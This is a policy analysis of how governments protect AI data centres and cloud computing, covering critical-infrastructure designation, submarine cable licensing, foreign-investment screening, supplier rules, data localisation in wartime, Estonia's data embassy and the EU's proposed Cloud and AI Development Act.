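A House subcommittee hearing on 29 April examined how the Department of Homeland Security should protect data centres, telecoms networks and space systems. Andy Ogles, the subcommittee's Republican chair, said American rules do not make clear which agency should understand the risks to data centres or lead the response to an attack, according to ClearanceJobs.

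None of the four witnesses asked for a data centre sector in their written testimony. Montgomery wanted space systems to become the seventeenth sector and Congress to make CISA explain where data centres fit in the existing ones. Scott Algeier, who runs an organisation through which technology companies share information about threats, said CISA had wanted to meet its data centre group to learn what data centres depend on. The meetings did not take place because a government shutdown had put the CISA team on furlough. Algeier also testified that the industry councils for each sector had not met their lead agencies in over a year, since the department ended the legal framework for those meetings in March 2025.

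In June, the American Security Project, a policy group, proposed making AI data centres a sector under CISA. The president would do this by amending or replacing Memorandum 22. The group recommends using the size threshold in Executive Order 14318, a 2025 order on faster permits. That order covers data centres that need more than 100 megawatts of new load for AI, so the example site would just miss the threshold. CISA would write minimum security standards with the National Institute of Standards and Technology. As an alternative, the group suggests H.R. 5927, a bill in Congress that would extend emergency industrial powers to designated AI projects.

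The best part of the proposal concerns what data centres depend on. The Environmental Protection Agency is responsible for water and the Department of Energy for power, but according to the American Security Project no federal body deals with the links between these systems. Many of the water systems that serve large groups of data centres are small utilities with few technical staff and outdated controls. Attackers could also start and stop computing jobs to make one data centre's demand for power jump or fall by more than 100 megawatts, which might set off failures across the local grid. The group wants a permanent body to map these links and run joint exercises. This is a good idea, but the agencies could set up such a body without adding a sector.

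Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit, made a broader proposal in August. Its AI sector would include model developers, AI data centres, AI chip design and manufacture, the platforms that deliver AI to customers, and power plants and communications links built for AI. The president would name a lead agency to work with companies on security standards, and the government would identify the sector's most important companies.

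CISA had proposed evaluating space systems and the bioeconomy (industries based on biotechnology) as possible sectors, but neither made the 2024 list. Officials said that space was already part of so many sectors that a separate one made no sense, and that the bioeconomy's risks were not distinctive enough. The nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that AI should still get its own sector because no existing authority covers AI's risks on the necessary scale and some of those risks have no parallel elsewhere. It points to thefts of model weights, tampering with training data, and the chance that a flaw in one widely used model spreads to everything built on it.

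This answer works better for models than for data centres, because drones, failed pumps and lost grid connections also threaten many other kinds of infrastructure. The objection to a space sector also seems to apply to AI, since much of the nonprofit's evidence is that AI is spreading through finance, energy and government.

GovCIO Media's *CISA is Evolving How it Defines Critical Infrastructure* reports that Nick Andersen, CISA's acting director, said the agency is shifting its focus from broad sectors to the specific systems whose loss would do the most damage. Andersen called the data centres and communications links behind AI "probably critical" but described AI itself as something that infrastructure produces. In March, he argued that working relationships, rather than formal designations, should determine which agency takes the lead, CyberScoop reported. The list of critical infrastructure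 sectors still had 16 entries in August.

Andersen's approach could protect an important data centre without creating a new sector, and a list of vital sites would be more useful in an emergency than a label covering thousands of companies. But an operator needs to know whether it is on the list and whom to call. If that depends on existing relationships, the approach may work well for Amazon and badly for a new company such as Lancium.

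### Would a new sector help?

The most common objection is that a critical infrastructure label changes little without money and staff. McKay's *Who's Going to Protect America's Infrastructure After Trump Gutted CISA?* (2026) reports that CISA has lost roughly a third of its workforce. In April, Montgomery put vacancies in key areas at 40 percent and noted that the president's 2027 budget proposed a further cut of $707 million. The agency is also ending six free security assessment programmes, according to a security company owner quoted by Security Magazine. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security firm, told ClearanceJobs that policymakers are choosing ceremony over substance if agencies like CISA lose capacity while data centres grow more important.

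Supporters agree that designation is only a start, and the American Security Project's proposal includes more money and staff for CISA. Designation also affects how agencies divide existing resources, but on a fixed budget, more help for data centres means less for others. Those others could include small water utilities, which, unlike Amazon, often cannot pay for their own security tests. Moving CISA's remaining staff from water systems to data centres could even make the data centres less safe, since many of them need that water for cooling.

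Existing sectors also work unevenly. Bob Kolasky, who used to run CISA's risk management centre, told CyberScoop that the 16 sectors are "all over the place" in how they function. The latest publicly available plan for communications, one of the two sectors that cover data centres, is from 2015, Montgomery testified, and CISA has still not assessed whether its support for the sector works, although government auditors told it to in 2021. A new sector could easily have the same problems.

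The industry councils stopped meeting because they lost their legal protection, and the Department of Homeland Security introduced a replacement called ANCHOR-CI in July. It lets CISA's director add individual companies to existing sectors, which weakens the case for creating a new sector. Kolasky is unsure whether ANCHOR-CI will improve on the old system, but expects the government to eventually designate data centre operators and companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

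Agencies would probably compete to lead an AI sector. Matt Hayden, a former homeland security official, told CyberScoop that the effort to create a space sector ran into the same difficulty, because everyone in government has to agree on who is in charge. The Commerce and Treasury departments already have prominent roles in AI policy. CISA's position looks weak because the White House left it out of its new AI task force (Geller, 2026, *As the White House touts its AI task force, CISA is conspicuously missing*). Experts told Geller that the task force could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without CISA.

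Jessica Maksimov, who co-wrote *The Invisible Backbone*, prefers CISA because it already coordinates across departments and has worked with several sectors. It may also be better to have the dispute over the lead agency before an attack than during one. An industry source told Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) that the staff cuts and doubts about CISA's future had already made it harder for companies to know where to send threat information. This is a good argument for naming a lead agency for data centres, but the president could simply confirm CISA's existing role.

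A broad definition could also cover too many companies. The nonprofit's version would put a chip designer, a fibre route and an AI laboratory in one sector, although they have little in common when something breaks. Algeier's organisation has already complained that CISA's proposed rules on reporting cyber incidents would give the agency more information than it could process. Both proposals include ways to limit coverage. Americans for Responsible Innovation would have officials classify AI systems by their uses and possible harm, and the American Security Project would cover only the largest sites.

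A 100-megawatt threshold would be simple to apply, but the October attacks on Yandex suggest that it is too high. The attacks interrupted payments and glucose monitoring, yet the three sites hit averaged less than 40 megawatts each, so a typical one would not have qualified. Britain's 1-megawatt threshold would have covered all three, but also a great many less important data centres. A better American rule would probably combine a low size threshold with Australia's test of who the customers are, and reserve the strictest duties for sites whose customers could not quickly move elsewhere.

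## Rules on who may own, finance and supply a data centre

Once a government knows which data centres matter most, it can decide who may buy into them, lend to them or service their equipment. These rules target people who can get access legally, such as a maintenance firm that has the password to the cooling controls and doesn't need to break in as a hacker would.

An owner or supplier could use this access to spy. British intelligence did so in the late nineteenth century through a telegraph cable hub in the village of Porthcurno, as Sherman (2021) recounts in *Cyber defense across the ocean floor*. At an AI data centre, a spy would probably want the model weights or customers' data. An owner or supplier could also use the access for sabotage. In October 2026 attackers took over refrigeration controllers at hundreds of French supermarkets and raised the temperature, forcing affected shops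 to discard stock, according to *Data Center Security* (2026), a briefing for developers by the law firm WilmerHale. A contractor who maintains a data centre's chillers could overheat its chips in a similar way.

Whoever controls a system can also deny others access to it. Yemen's government shut down the country's internet in 2015, which was easier because only two cables ran into the country. A manufacturer could do slower damage by withholding spare parts or software updates. All these risks are worse when control is hidden, for example when a side agreement gives an investor a veto that the share register doesn't show.

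The size of a stake is a poor guide to how much harm its owner could do. A pension fund with 60 percent of a property company may never see the inside of a data hall, while an investor with 4 percent and a board seat can read the security plans. A maintenance firm may own nothing and still be able to switch off the pumps. Remote access increases the risk. Sherman warned that cable companies were moving control of their equipment into central management software, so one compromised login could affect a whole network.

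Stakes are harder to measure when they are held through a chain of companies. American cable reviewers generally multiply the percentages along the chain, so a fund that owns 30 percent of a holding company that owns 30 percent of a cable operator has a 9 percent interest in the operator. If a link reaches 50 percent or gives actual control, the reviewers may count that link as 100 percent. A fund that owns 60 percent of the same holding company would then have a 30 percent interest in the operator, instead of 18 percent.

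### How a submarine cable gets its licence

The American licence for submarine cables is the most developed model of an ownership rule. A 1921 law requires a licence to land any cable that connects the United States to a foreign country. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) issues the licences with the State Department's approval, and the government can refuse or revoke them on security grounds. This gives officials leverage over the owner for as long as the cable operates, which a one-off review of a sale does not.

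An applicant for a submarine cable licence first has to answer the FCC's *Standard Questions for Submarine Cable Landing License Application* (2020), which ask for every owner with a stake of at least 5 percent, the source of each applicant's funding, and the suppliers that will build and maintain the main equipment. They also ask who will have remote access and which government bodies will be customers.

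Team Telecom, a group of officials from the departments of Justice, Homeland Security and Defense, then reviews the answers. Its initial review lasts 120 days, usually counted from when the group considers the answers complete. If it finds risks that the applicant can reduce, the two sides negotiate a national security agreement. The FCC makes compliance a condition of the licence, so a company that breaks the agreement can lose its right to operate the cable.

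### The Pacific Light cable

In 2017, a Hong Kong company, Pacific Light Data Communication, and subsidiaries of Google and Facebook applied to connect the United States with Hong Kong, Taiwan and the Philippines with an undersea cable. The FCC gave them temporary permission to build and test the American end while it reviewed the application.

Team Telecom recommended against the Hong Kong connection in June 2020. The Department of Justice's *Team Telecom Recommends that the FCC Deny Pacific Light Cable Network* gave several reasons. The Hong Kong company belonged to Dr Peng Group, China's fourth-largest telecoms provider, which had ties to Chinese intelligence and duties under Chinese intelligence law. Officials also doubted whether the group had complied with American law in earlier acquisitions. They were concerned that such a fast, high-capacity cable would draw traffic for the rest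 of Asia through Hong Kong, where China could collect it. That last problem would have arisen even if all the cable's owners had been American.

The companies withdrew their application that August. Google's and Facebook's subsidiaries reapplied without the Hong Kong connection and received a licence in January 2022, more than four years after the original application.

The Hong Kong company still owns four of the six fibre pairs in the main trunk, which gives it about two thirds of the votes on shared equipment. Google and Meta (formerly Facebook) have a sixth each. But the Hong Kong company's fibres are not in use, its section to Hong Kong is disconnected, and it has no access to the working parts of the cable. Google controls the equipment where the cable lands near Los Angeles.

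Equinix, a data centre company, owns the building there. The FCC (2022) exempted Equinix from the licence requirement because Google decides who may enter the locked cages that hold the equipment. Equinix's staff can enter only for maintenance under Google's instructions, for unrelated work that Google can supervise, or in an emergency. Officials cared more about who could touch the equipment than about who owned the building or most of the fibre. At Abilene, the same approach might give Lancium, the landowner, fewer duties than a contractor who can adjust the pumps from another city.

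Google's promises are detailed. Under the Department of Justice's *National Security Agreement* with the company, Google must:

- appoint a security officer who is an American citizen, and give officials a contact line that is open around the clock;
- supply network maps, a list of maintenance and repair contracts, and a plan for restoring service;
- get approval before giving anyone new unescorted access to the American equipment, except in an emergency;
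- be able to cut traffic to and from the United States within 24 hours of notice;
- tell officials within 48 hours if it believes the Hong Kong company has tried to influence how it runs the cable.

The officials who closed off one route also got Google and Meta to agree to seek connection points in more Asian countries and to assess the risks to sensitive data every year, according to the Department of Justice's *Team Telecom Recommends FCC Grant Google and Meta Licenses for Undersea Cable*.

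### The foreign adversary rules

The FCC has since turned much of this case-by-case practice into general rules. Its *Review of Submarine Cable Landing License Rules and Procedures* (2025) presumes that an applicant owned, controlled or directed by a foreign adversary cannot hold a licence. The foreign adversaries are China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and the Maduro regime in Venezuela. An applicant can overcome the presumption only with "clear and convincing" evidence.

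A 10 percent stake can count as ownership under these rules. Control can also come from a board seat, a special share or a contract. The FCC considered including any company subject to an adversary's "influence", but dropped the word because every major global company is subject to some influence from Beijing. Existing licence holders that would fail the new test can keep their licences, but they must report every year on their ownership and operations.

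Under the 2025 rules, a company could still run part of a cable without a licence by leasing capacity and installing its own terminal equipment, which connects the cable to the network on land. *FCC Adopts New Submarine Cable Licensing Regime*, a summary by the law firm Akin, explains that owners of this equipment can disrupt a cable or manipulate its data. The 2025 order stopped licensees from making new leases that would give adversary-controlled companies this power, and in June 2026 the FCC (2026) introduced licences for the equipment's owners and operators.

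The 2026 order also bans main equipment if an adversary-controlled company carried out any major stage of its production, including design and assembly, according to another law firm's summary, Greenberg Traurig's *FCC Establishes New Submarine Cable Licensing Requirements, Seeks Comment on Additional Measures* (2026). Cable owners may not use service providers that such companies control or that can access the cable from an adversary country.

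Cable applicants that meet ten security standards will usually skip the Team Telecom review. Any adversary stake in the cable, even below 5 percent, disqualifies an applicant from this exemption, as does adversary financing that affects the cable. Other standards require applicants to report their capacity leases each year and serious security incidents within 72 hours. The exemption is sensible because companies with simple ownership structures get faster decisions and officials can spend more time on difficult cases. But Greenberg Traurig points out that it may disadvantage cables with many partners, and shared cables have long been a cheap way for smaller companies to get capacity.

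### Investment screening for data centres

The United States has no equivalent licence for data centres. The nearest substitute is the review of foreign deals by the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of agencies led by the Treasury. CFIUS can attach conditions to a deal or ask the president to block or reverse it.

CFIUS can review any deal that gives a foreign buyer control of an American business. Control means power over important decisions, so no minimum stake is required. CFIUS can review a stake that doesn't give control only if the business develops or makes critical technology, runs infrastructure listed in the rules or holds sensitive data about Americans. The stake must also give the investor more than a financial return, such as a board seat, access to technical secrets or a say in how the business uses its technology or data.

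Most data centres are not on the infrastructure list, although it includes those that share a site with a submarine cable landing station. Others may qualify because they hold data on many people, typically more than a million. A company that only hosts training runs might not meet any of the tests, since buying advanced chips doesn't count as making them. It might also fall outside Australia's test, which is based on a data centre's customers.

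Separate rules apply to land. CFIUS can review a foreign purchase or lease near listed military bases or in certain ports, even if no business operates there yet. Dyess Air Force Base, at Abilene, has been on the list since 2023, and the rules cover land within 100 miles of it. A foreign company that leased land for another campus nearby could face a review, although the rules exempt much urban land more than a mile from a base.

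In 2022 MineOne, a company majority-owned by Chinese nationals, bought land within a mile of a nuclear missile base in Wyoming and began installing computers to mine cryptocurrency. It did not notify the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which investigated the purchase after a tip from the public. In May 2024 President Biden ordered the company to remove its equipment and sell the land. CFIUS could act against this computing site only because it was near the base and somebody had reported it.

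The UK's National Security and Investment Act 2021 relies more on fixed thresholds. It lists 17 sensitive sectors, including data infrastructure. Buyers, including British ones, must notify the government before they acquire more than 25 percent of a company in one of these sectors, and a deal that goes ahead without approval is void. The original data infrastructure category focused on systems that serve certain public bodies. In July 2025 the government proposed extending it to more data centres, particularly those that companies run for outside customers.

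Ministers can also examine smaller stakes that give a buyer material influence, as well as purchases of land or equipment. Gaining the right to use or direct an asset can be enough for the act to apply, so it could in principle cover a lease of a data hall or a large cluster of chips. The parties to these deals do not have to notify the government, so it may have to find out about them another way.

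In the European Union, national governments decide whether to block an investment. In December 2025, negotiators agreed a revised regulation that requires every member state to screen foreign investment, at a minimum in areas such as AI, semiconductors and critical digital infrastructure. Designating a data centre as critical could therefore affect whether a foreign buyer needs approval. The revision also covers purchases made through an EU company that a foreign investor controls, which would otherwise be an easy way to avoid screening.

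### Chips, power equipment and building controls

Investment screening usually doesn't cover suppliers, because selling a pump or a software update doesn't give the seller a stake in the business. Supplier rules cover some of these sales, but they often apply only to particular customers.

The best-known American chip rules limit exports, and fewer rules govern what a data centre may install. From December 2027, US federal agencies may not buy electronics for critical systems if those electronics contain chips from any of three Chinese manufacturers, two of which make memory. Reuters reported in November 2025 that Chinese officials had told state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips.

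American law bars federal agencies from dealing with contractors that rely on equipment from five Chinese companies, including the camera makers Hikvision and Dahua. A cloud company that wants government business must therefore keep these cameras out of its own systems, even where it serves only private customers. It is less clear whether the rule covers cameras that belong to the company's landlord. A private AI training campus without federal contracts may face no such restriction.

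Foreign power equipment has proved difficult to restrict. President Trump issued an order in 2020 that allowed the Energy Department to ban grid equipment from foreign adversaries, and the department used it to restrict utilities that supply important defence sites. The Biden administration suspended the order in January 2021 and withdrew the restrictions that April. A broad ban would also be expensive for data centre developers if it lengthened the wait for transformers.

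WilmerHale advises developers to find out where their power, cooling and control equipment comes from, who writes and updates its software, and who ultimately owns each supplier. It also points to the Justice Department's Data Security Program, which restricts investment, employment and supplier agreements that would give people linked to certain countries access to sensitive data about Americans. The program covers some maintenance contracts, but it might not cover a contractor who could overheat the chips without seeing any data.

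The table compares how the rules treat the main routes to influence. EU coverage varies with national law.

| Route to influence | US submarine cable rules | CFIUS | UK act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minority stake | Disclosure from 5%; an adversary stake of 10% can bar the applicant | Only with control, or with special rights in a sensitive business | Notification above 25% in listed sectors; ministers can examine smaller stakes |
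| Lease of land or building | Building owner needs no licence if it lacks control | Land near listed bases and ports | Ministers can examine it, but no duty to notify |
| Loan | Applicants disclose funding; adversary money rules out the fast track | Usually only when default could give the lender control | Usually only when the lender gains control |
| Renting capacity or chips | Limits on leases that give control of terminal equipment | Generally outside | Ministers can examine rights over equipment, but no duty to notify |
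| Maintenance or supply contract | Bans on adversary equipment and service providers | Generally outside unless it comes with an investment | Generally outside |

The biggest gap in the rules at a site like Abilene concerns customers and software suppliers. CFIUS could review a foreign bid for Crusoe or a foreign lease of land near the air base. It would have much less power to review a foreign company that rented 100,000 chips from Oracle, or the firm that updates the cooling software. A licence modelled on those for submarine cables could require the operator to disclose all of these relationships and report any changes.

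### The case against shutting owners out

In *Weaponized Interdependence or Shared Resilience?*, Cannon (2026) argues that governments are damaging the undersea cable network by trying to secure it. Cables have been reliable because companies from many countries share them and reroute traffic for each other. If each bloc builds its own routes and bans the other's suppliers, the network costs more and has fewer alternatives when something breaks. Cannon also thinks that sharing deters attacks in peacetime, since a state that cuts a cable may slow its own traffic. A state loses that reason for restraint once its rivals have a separate network.

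Four of the six fibre pairs on Pacific Light's 11,800-kilometre trunk are idle, which is some evidence for the argument about redundancy. Each working pair can carry at least 24 terabits per second, so if the idle pairs are similar, the settlement left at least 96 terabits per second unused. According to Opderbeck's *Untwisting the Security of Undersea Internet Cables*, four companies make and install about 98 percent of undersea cables. One of them is Chinese, and a country that excludes it can choose from only the other three.

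The deterrence argument is weaker for data centres. A state may share a cable with its rival, but it rarely runs its own important services in its rival's data centres. Cannon also accepts that spying is a real risk, and redundancy does not reduce it. An untrustworthy partner in a shared cluster could copy model weights without causing an outage.

Excluding only adversaries would probably cost American AI data centres less than exclusion cost Pacific Light. The known funding for Abilene comes mainly from American companies. A ban on all foreign investors would be much more expensive, because Stargate's backers include Japan's SoftBank and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX. Such a ban could leave less money for the spare sites that redundancy requires.

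Opderbeck supports the FCC's security plans but objects to presuming that certain applicants are unfit, because this weakens their right to a fair hearing. Opderbeck also warns that a rule against false statements about national security could be used against the government's critics. That danger seems limited, since the rule covers only materially false statements or fraud, but presuming that applicants are unfit does make mistakes harder to correct. The FCC noted that no company or group that commented on the proposal opposed the presumption against foreign adversaries.

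The critics are right that ownership rules do not stop an outside attack. Banning Iranian investors from AWS would not have prevented Iran from hitting the company's data centres. Disclosure could still help after an attack. Pacific Light's agreement gives officials a network map, a list of repair contractors and a restoration plan, all of which would be useful after a bombing or sabotage. A government could require these from every important data centre and ban only owners it has good reason to distrust.

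### Whether anyone checks

Security agreements are only useful if officials enforce them, and enforcement has been uneven. The FCC revoked the operating authority of China Telecom's US subsidiary in 2021, partly because the company had broken promises in a 2007 security agreement. Federal courts have upheld this and similar decisions. But a Senate investigation in 2020 found that officials had visited the company only twice in more than ten years, so a breach could easily have gone unnoticed for a long time.

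In 2024, CFIUS announced a $60 million penalty against T-Mobile for breaking conditions it had accepted in 2018 as part of its merger with Sprint. T-Mobile had failed to prevent unauthorised access to sensitive data and to report some of the incidents promptly. The penalty was small for a company of T-Mobile's size, but it shows that officials sometimes follow up years after a deal.

There is less evidence about the new cable rules. Some of the 2025 rules had no effective date until a July 2026 notice, cited in an FCC document (2026). Most of the 2026 order took effect on 25 September, according to *Federal Communications Commission* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's auditors.

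Companies are already arguing about who should do the checking. INCOMPAS (2026), a telecoms trade association, told the FCC in August that cable licensees should not have to police other companies' terminal equipment. Data centres would have the same problem. If Crusoe held the licence for Abilene, it might have to check the contractors of its tenant, Oracle, which could refuse to show it the contracts.

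## Computing hosted abroad or run by a foreign company

Investment screening helps a government control who buys into data centres in its territory. It helps much less when the country's ministries and hospitals already run on computers in another state, or on computers at home that a foreign company controls. Three non-EU hyperscalers (companies that run cloud data centres at very large scale) control more than 70 percent of the European cloud market, according to the European Commission's proposed *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026). European providers' share fell from 29 percent in 2017 to 15 percent in 2022 and has not recovered.

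### Location, operator and legal reach

Governments that worry about depending on foreign computing often say they want "sovereign" computing. The word can mean that data stays on national soil, that a national company runs the service, or that no foreign state can give the provider orders. A customer can easily have one of these protections without the other two.

Suppose a German hospital keeps its patient records in Amazon's Frankfurt region. The records stay in Germany, and German inspectors can visit the building. But Amazon, an American company, runs the software that manages the servers and can suspend the hospital's account. Under the CLOUD Act, a US law from 2018, American authorities can also require a provider under US jurisdiction to hand over data it controls, wherever the servers are. A Microsoft executive told a French Senate inquiry in June 2025 that the company could not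 guarantee that French public data would never go to American authorities without France's consent, although this had not happened so far.

Foreign courts also have some power over a domestic provider if it sells abroad. In 2025 a Canadian court ordered the French cloud company OVHcloud, which does business in Canada, to produce customer data from servers in France, Britain and Australia.

Customers can reduce the risk by encrypting stored files and keeping the keys themselves, so that the provider can hand over only scrambled data. This works well for backups but is harder for AI, since a model normally needs readable text to answer a question. Some newer chips keep data encrypted in memory while they work on it, but this doesn't stop a provider from closing the customer's account.

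### Localisation rules in wartime

Data localisation rules require companies or public bodies to keep certain data inside the country. They make it easier for regulators to inspect the servers and for local courts to enforce their orders. The United States, for example, requires cloud contractors to keep its defence data in the country or on Defense Department premises unless an official authorises otherwise, according to Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*.

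After the Iranian strikes in March 2026, AWS advised customers to move their work to regions outside the conflict area. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, treats this as a challenge to the case for localisation, because a company with sites around the world can offer resilience that data centres in a single country may not. Customers under a localisation rule could not follow AWS's advice unless a regulator gave permission in time.

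Permission to move data may come too late if it is given only after the first strike, because large amounts of data take days to copy. Sending a petabyte (a million gigabytes) over a 10-gigabit-per-second link takes more than nine days, even at full speed. The war began on 28 February and the drones hit AWS on 1 March, so a Gulf bank that started copying when the war began would have had about a day before the strike.

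A better rule would let organisations keep an encrypted copy abroad in peacetime and hold the keys at home. A foreign court that seized the copy could not read it. The organisation would also need a spare key outside the country, perhaps in an embassy, because the backup is useless if the only key is destroyed with the data centre. Running a service from abroad is more difficult, since the organisation has to decrypt the data there. Regulators would need to agree beforehand on when it may do so.

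Moving to another region of an American cloud provider doesn't remove every danger. RUSI notes that Tasnim, an Iranian news agency, published a list of "legitimate targets" that included offices and infrastructure of AWS, Google, Microsoft, IBM, Oracle and Nvidia. A state that hosts a neighbour's tax records during a war may therefore be hosting a target, and RUSI asks whether governments are prepared for other countries to rely on foreign-owned data centres in their territory.

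### Ukraine's transfer in 2022

Until early 2022, Ukrainian law kept government data out of the public cloud, and ministries ran their systems on servers in their own buildings. On 17 February, a week before Russia's full-scale invasion, parliament passed a law that allowed government data to be stored in the cloud. In March the cabinet let agencies keep state data on clouds outside Ukraine while martial law lasted.

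AWS staff met Ukraine's ambassador in London on the day of the invasion and listed the records to save first, including the population register, land ownership and tax payments. AWS then sent suitcase-sized storage devices through Poland into Ukraine, where technicians loaded them with data for transfer to the cloud. AWS moved more than 10 petabytes during 2022, which would have taken about three months over a single 10-gigabit link. PrivatBank, the country's largest bank, moved 270 applications and 4 petabytes of customer data in under 45 days. Microsoft also helped ministries move to the cloud. Microsoft says one of Russia's early cruise missile attacks targeted a government data centre.

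Ukraine's experience is the best evidence that a state can keep working after it sends its data abroad, but Ukraine had advantages that another country may lack. Intelligence agencies had warned of the invasion for months, the western border stayed open, and American companies provided much of the service for free. Ukraine had little time to negotiate legal protection for its data, so it depended heavily on those companies' goodwill. A country less popular with the American government or these companies couldn't count on the same treatment.

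### Estonia's data embassy

In June 2017 Estonia signed an agreement with Luxembourg to keep copies of important state databases in a government data centre there. The copies cover ten priority systems, including the population register, the land register, court files and the treasury's records. If an attack or occupation cut off the servers in Estonia, officials could still use the copies to prove who is a citizen and who owns which house.

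The agreement between Estonia and Luxembourg gives the site that houses Estonia's servers legal immunity similar to an embassy's. Luxembourg's officials may not enter without Estonia's consent, and its courts and police may not search or seize the equipment or data. Under an ordinary rental contract, a Luxembourg judge could order a search of the servers, or a creditor of the Estonian state could try to seize them. The two governments wrote a special treaty because the Vienna Convention, which protects embassies and their archives, dates from 1961, and it was unclear whether it covered a room of servers without diplomats.

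The immunity binds only Luxembourg, so courts in a third country could still give orders to any company under their jurisdiction that controlled the data. Estonia largely avoids this problem because the Luxembourg state runs the building and Estonia controls its own systems. A data embassy in an American hyperscaler's building would need a promise from the United States as well as from the host country.

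Gulf states have tried to attract foreign data with similar legal offers. A 2018 Bahraini law lets foreign customers' data in Bahrain stay under the jurisdiction of their home country's courts, and a draft law Saudi Arabia published in 2025 would give foreign governments' data centres embassy-like privileges. Neither law would protect a data centre from a drone attack, and AWS could not recover data its customers held only in Bahrain. A government choosing a site for a data embassy should give distance from its likely enemies at least as much weight as legal terms.

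| Arrangement | Data on national soil | National operator | Protection from foreign orders | Copy survives an attack on the country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German hospital in Amazon's Frankfurt region | Yes | No | Little | Only with another copy abroad |
| French customer of OVHcloud in France | Yes | Yes | Partial | Only with another copy abroad |
| Ukraine's state data in 2022 | No | No | Little | Yes |
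| Estonia's data embassy | No | Yes | Strong, by treaty with the host | Yes |

Data embassies suit records better than AI services. The weights of a trillion-parameter model take up about two terabytes at 16-bit precision and would fit easily in a small server room. But answering a whole country's requests takes thousands of chips, and few governments would pay to keep those idle abroad.

### When the provider withdraws

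In 2025 Microsoft cut off Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, from some of its cloud and AI services. According to Just Security, the unit had reportedly used Microsoft's cloud in the Netherlands to store intercepted Palestinian phone calls and to run an OpenAI language model. Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. Microsoft said it had relied on its own business records and had not read the unit's files. It continued to provide cyber security services to Israel. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved the data out of the Netherlands before Microsoft cut it off.

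Microsoft's decision, which many people will think was right, shows that a company can end a service to a government's armed forces based on its own investigation, without going to court. The effect on Unit 8200 was probably limited because it had an alternative, which a hospital or a small state with all its systems on one cloud might not have.

Sometimes a provider withdraws service because of a government's action. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the EU imposed sanctions on the refiner. Nayara went to court in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services within days. India had not joined the sanctions, and neither Nayara nor Microsoft is a European company.

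On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for every customer worldwide, according to Mondaq's *EU's Data Sovereignty Response to US AI Bans*. The company called the order a misunderstanding that it expected to resolve. European customers would have lost access even if the models had been running on servers in their own countries.

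If a provider chooses to withdraw its service, a contract can limit the disruption by requiring several months' notice and the return of data in a format that another company can read. The EU's Data Act gives customers a right to switch cloud providers, normally with a transition of up to 30 days. But Microsoft or Anthropic can't promise to keep serving a customer if American law requires them to stop. Only an agreement between governments could limit withdrawals required by law, for example by exempting hospitals or giving them time to move. The customer's other protection is a tested alternative, which for AI probably means a model whose weights it can download and run itself.

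### The EU's cloud sovereignty proposal

The Commission presented its Cloud and AI Development Act on 3 June 2026. With narrow exceptions, public bodies could buy cloud services only from providers that meet one of four assurance levels. Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026), from the law firm Covington, summarises the requirements, each of which adds to those below it:

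- Level 1 providers must keep infrastructure and customer data in the EU. A foreign-controlled provider must also guarantee that it has no duty to report unexploited security flaws to foreign authorities.
- Level 2 providers must have all the staff who operate the service in the EU. Foreign-controlled providers need legal and technical measures to block foreign access to data and to keep the service running despite foreign sanctions or trade controls.
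- Level 3 is for providers under EU ownership and control. The Commission could also admit companies from countries that, among other things, have no power to make a provider disrupt its service.
- Level 4 has no exception for foreign countries, and providers must show that nobody outside the EU controls how their software develops.

According to Mondaq, the Commission expects about 70 percent of existing public-sector work to fall under level 1, around a fifth under level 2 and about 1 percent under level 4. That leaves somewhat under a tenth for level 3. Providers could assess themselves for level 1 but would need an independent audit for the other levels. Within a year of the law taking effect, and every two years after that, governments would decide which public activities need more than level 1. A public body that has to change provider would get at most 12 months, although a contracting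 authority could claim an exemption if the cost was disproportionate.

Level 1 is a localisation rule, but it covers the whole EU, so it would cause much less trouble in a war than a rule confined to the UAE. A provider could keep one copy in Tallinn and another in Lisbon, more than 3,000 kilometres away. Level 2 is harder to defend because it requires an American company to use engineering and company structure to avoid orders that American law may oblige it to obey. Mondaq suggests a US provider might have to ring-fence its European operations. For level 3, a more realistic route is a joint venture under European control, such as S3NS, a subsidiary of the French company Thales that works with Google.

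In *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, Irion (2026) and Zuzanna Warso of the think tank Open Future argue that the law would mostly preserve the status quo. American hyperscalers could still qualify for level 2, and public bodies whose work stays at level 1 would not have to assess the risks of foreign access or disruption. Irion and Warso want public bodies to spread their work over several providers by default, which the proposal only asks governments to consider. This would be an improvement, since a second provider helps whether the first is disabled by a drone, a software fault or a foreign order.

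The technology industry objects mainly to the cost. Peters (2026), in *EU Cloud Sovereignty Carries Hidden €115 Billion Price Tag*, cites a study that put the hidden cost at €115 billion, six times the Commission's estimate. Peters writes for the Computer and Communications Industry Association, whose members include Amazon and Google. They could lose business under the law, so the figure deserves some suspicion, but the gap is large enough that the Commission should defend its own estimate.

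On 18 November 2026 the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) still listed the proposal as legislation in progress, and according to Mondaq it is unlikely to be adopted before 2027. Euronews' *La UE quiere más soberanía en la nube y la IA* (2026) reported on 11 November that the European Parliament had presented a report on the proposal. Connect Europe, which represents telecoms operators, welcomed the report's direction but urged caution about extending mandatory sovereignty rules to private companies that run critical services, according to Telecompaper's *Connect Europe urges caution over EU CADA plans*. The Commission's text lets such companies assess their risks voluntarily, but the Commission could later make these assessments compulsory in some sectors. The Research Service also noted that several critics, mostly from outside the EU, consider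 the proposal discriminatory.

### Chip licences as ownership rules

Irion and Warso also point out that the four levels do not cover hardware. A level 4 cloud could be European in every other respect and still run on American-designed AI chips. Since late 2023, companies have needed a licence from the US Commerce Department to send the most advanced of these chips to many countries, including the UAE and Saudi Arabia. The department can attach conditions to a licence, which gives American officials a say in who runs data centres in other countries.

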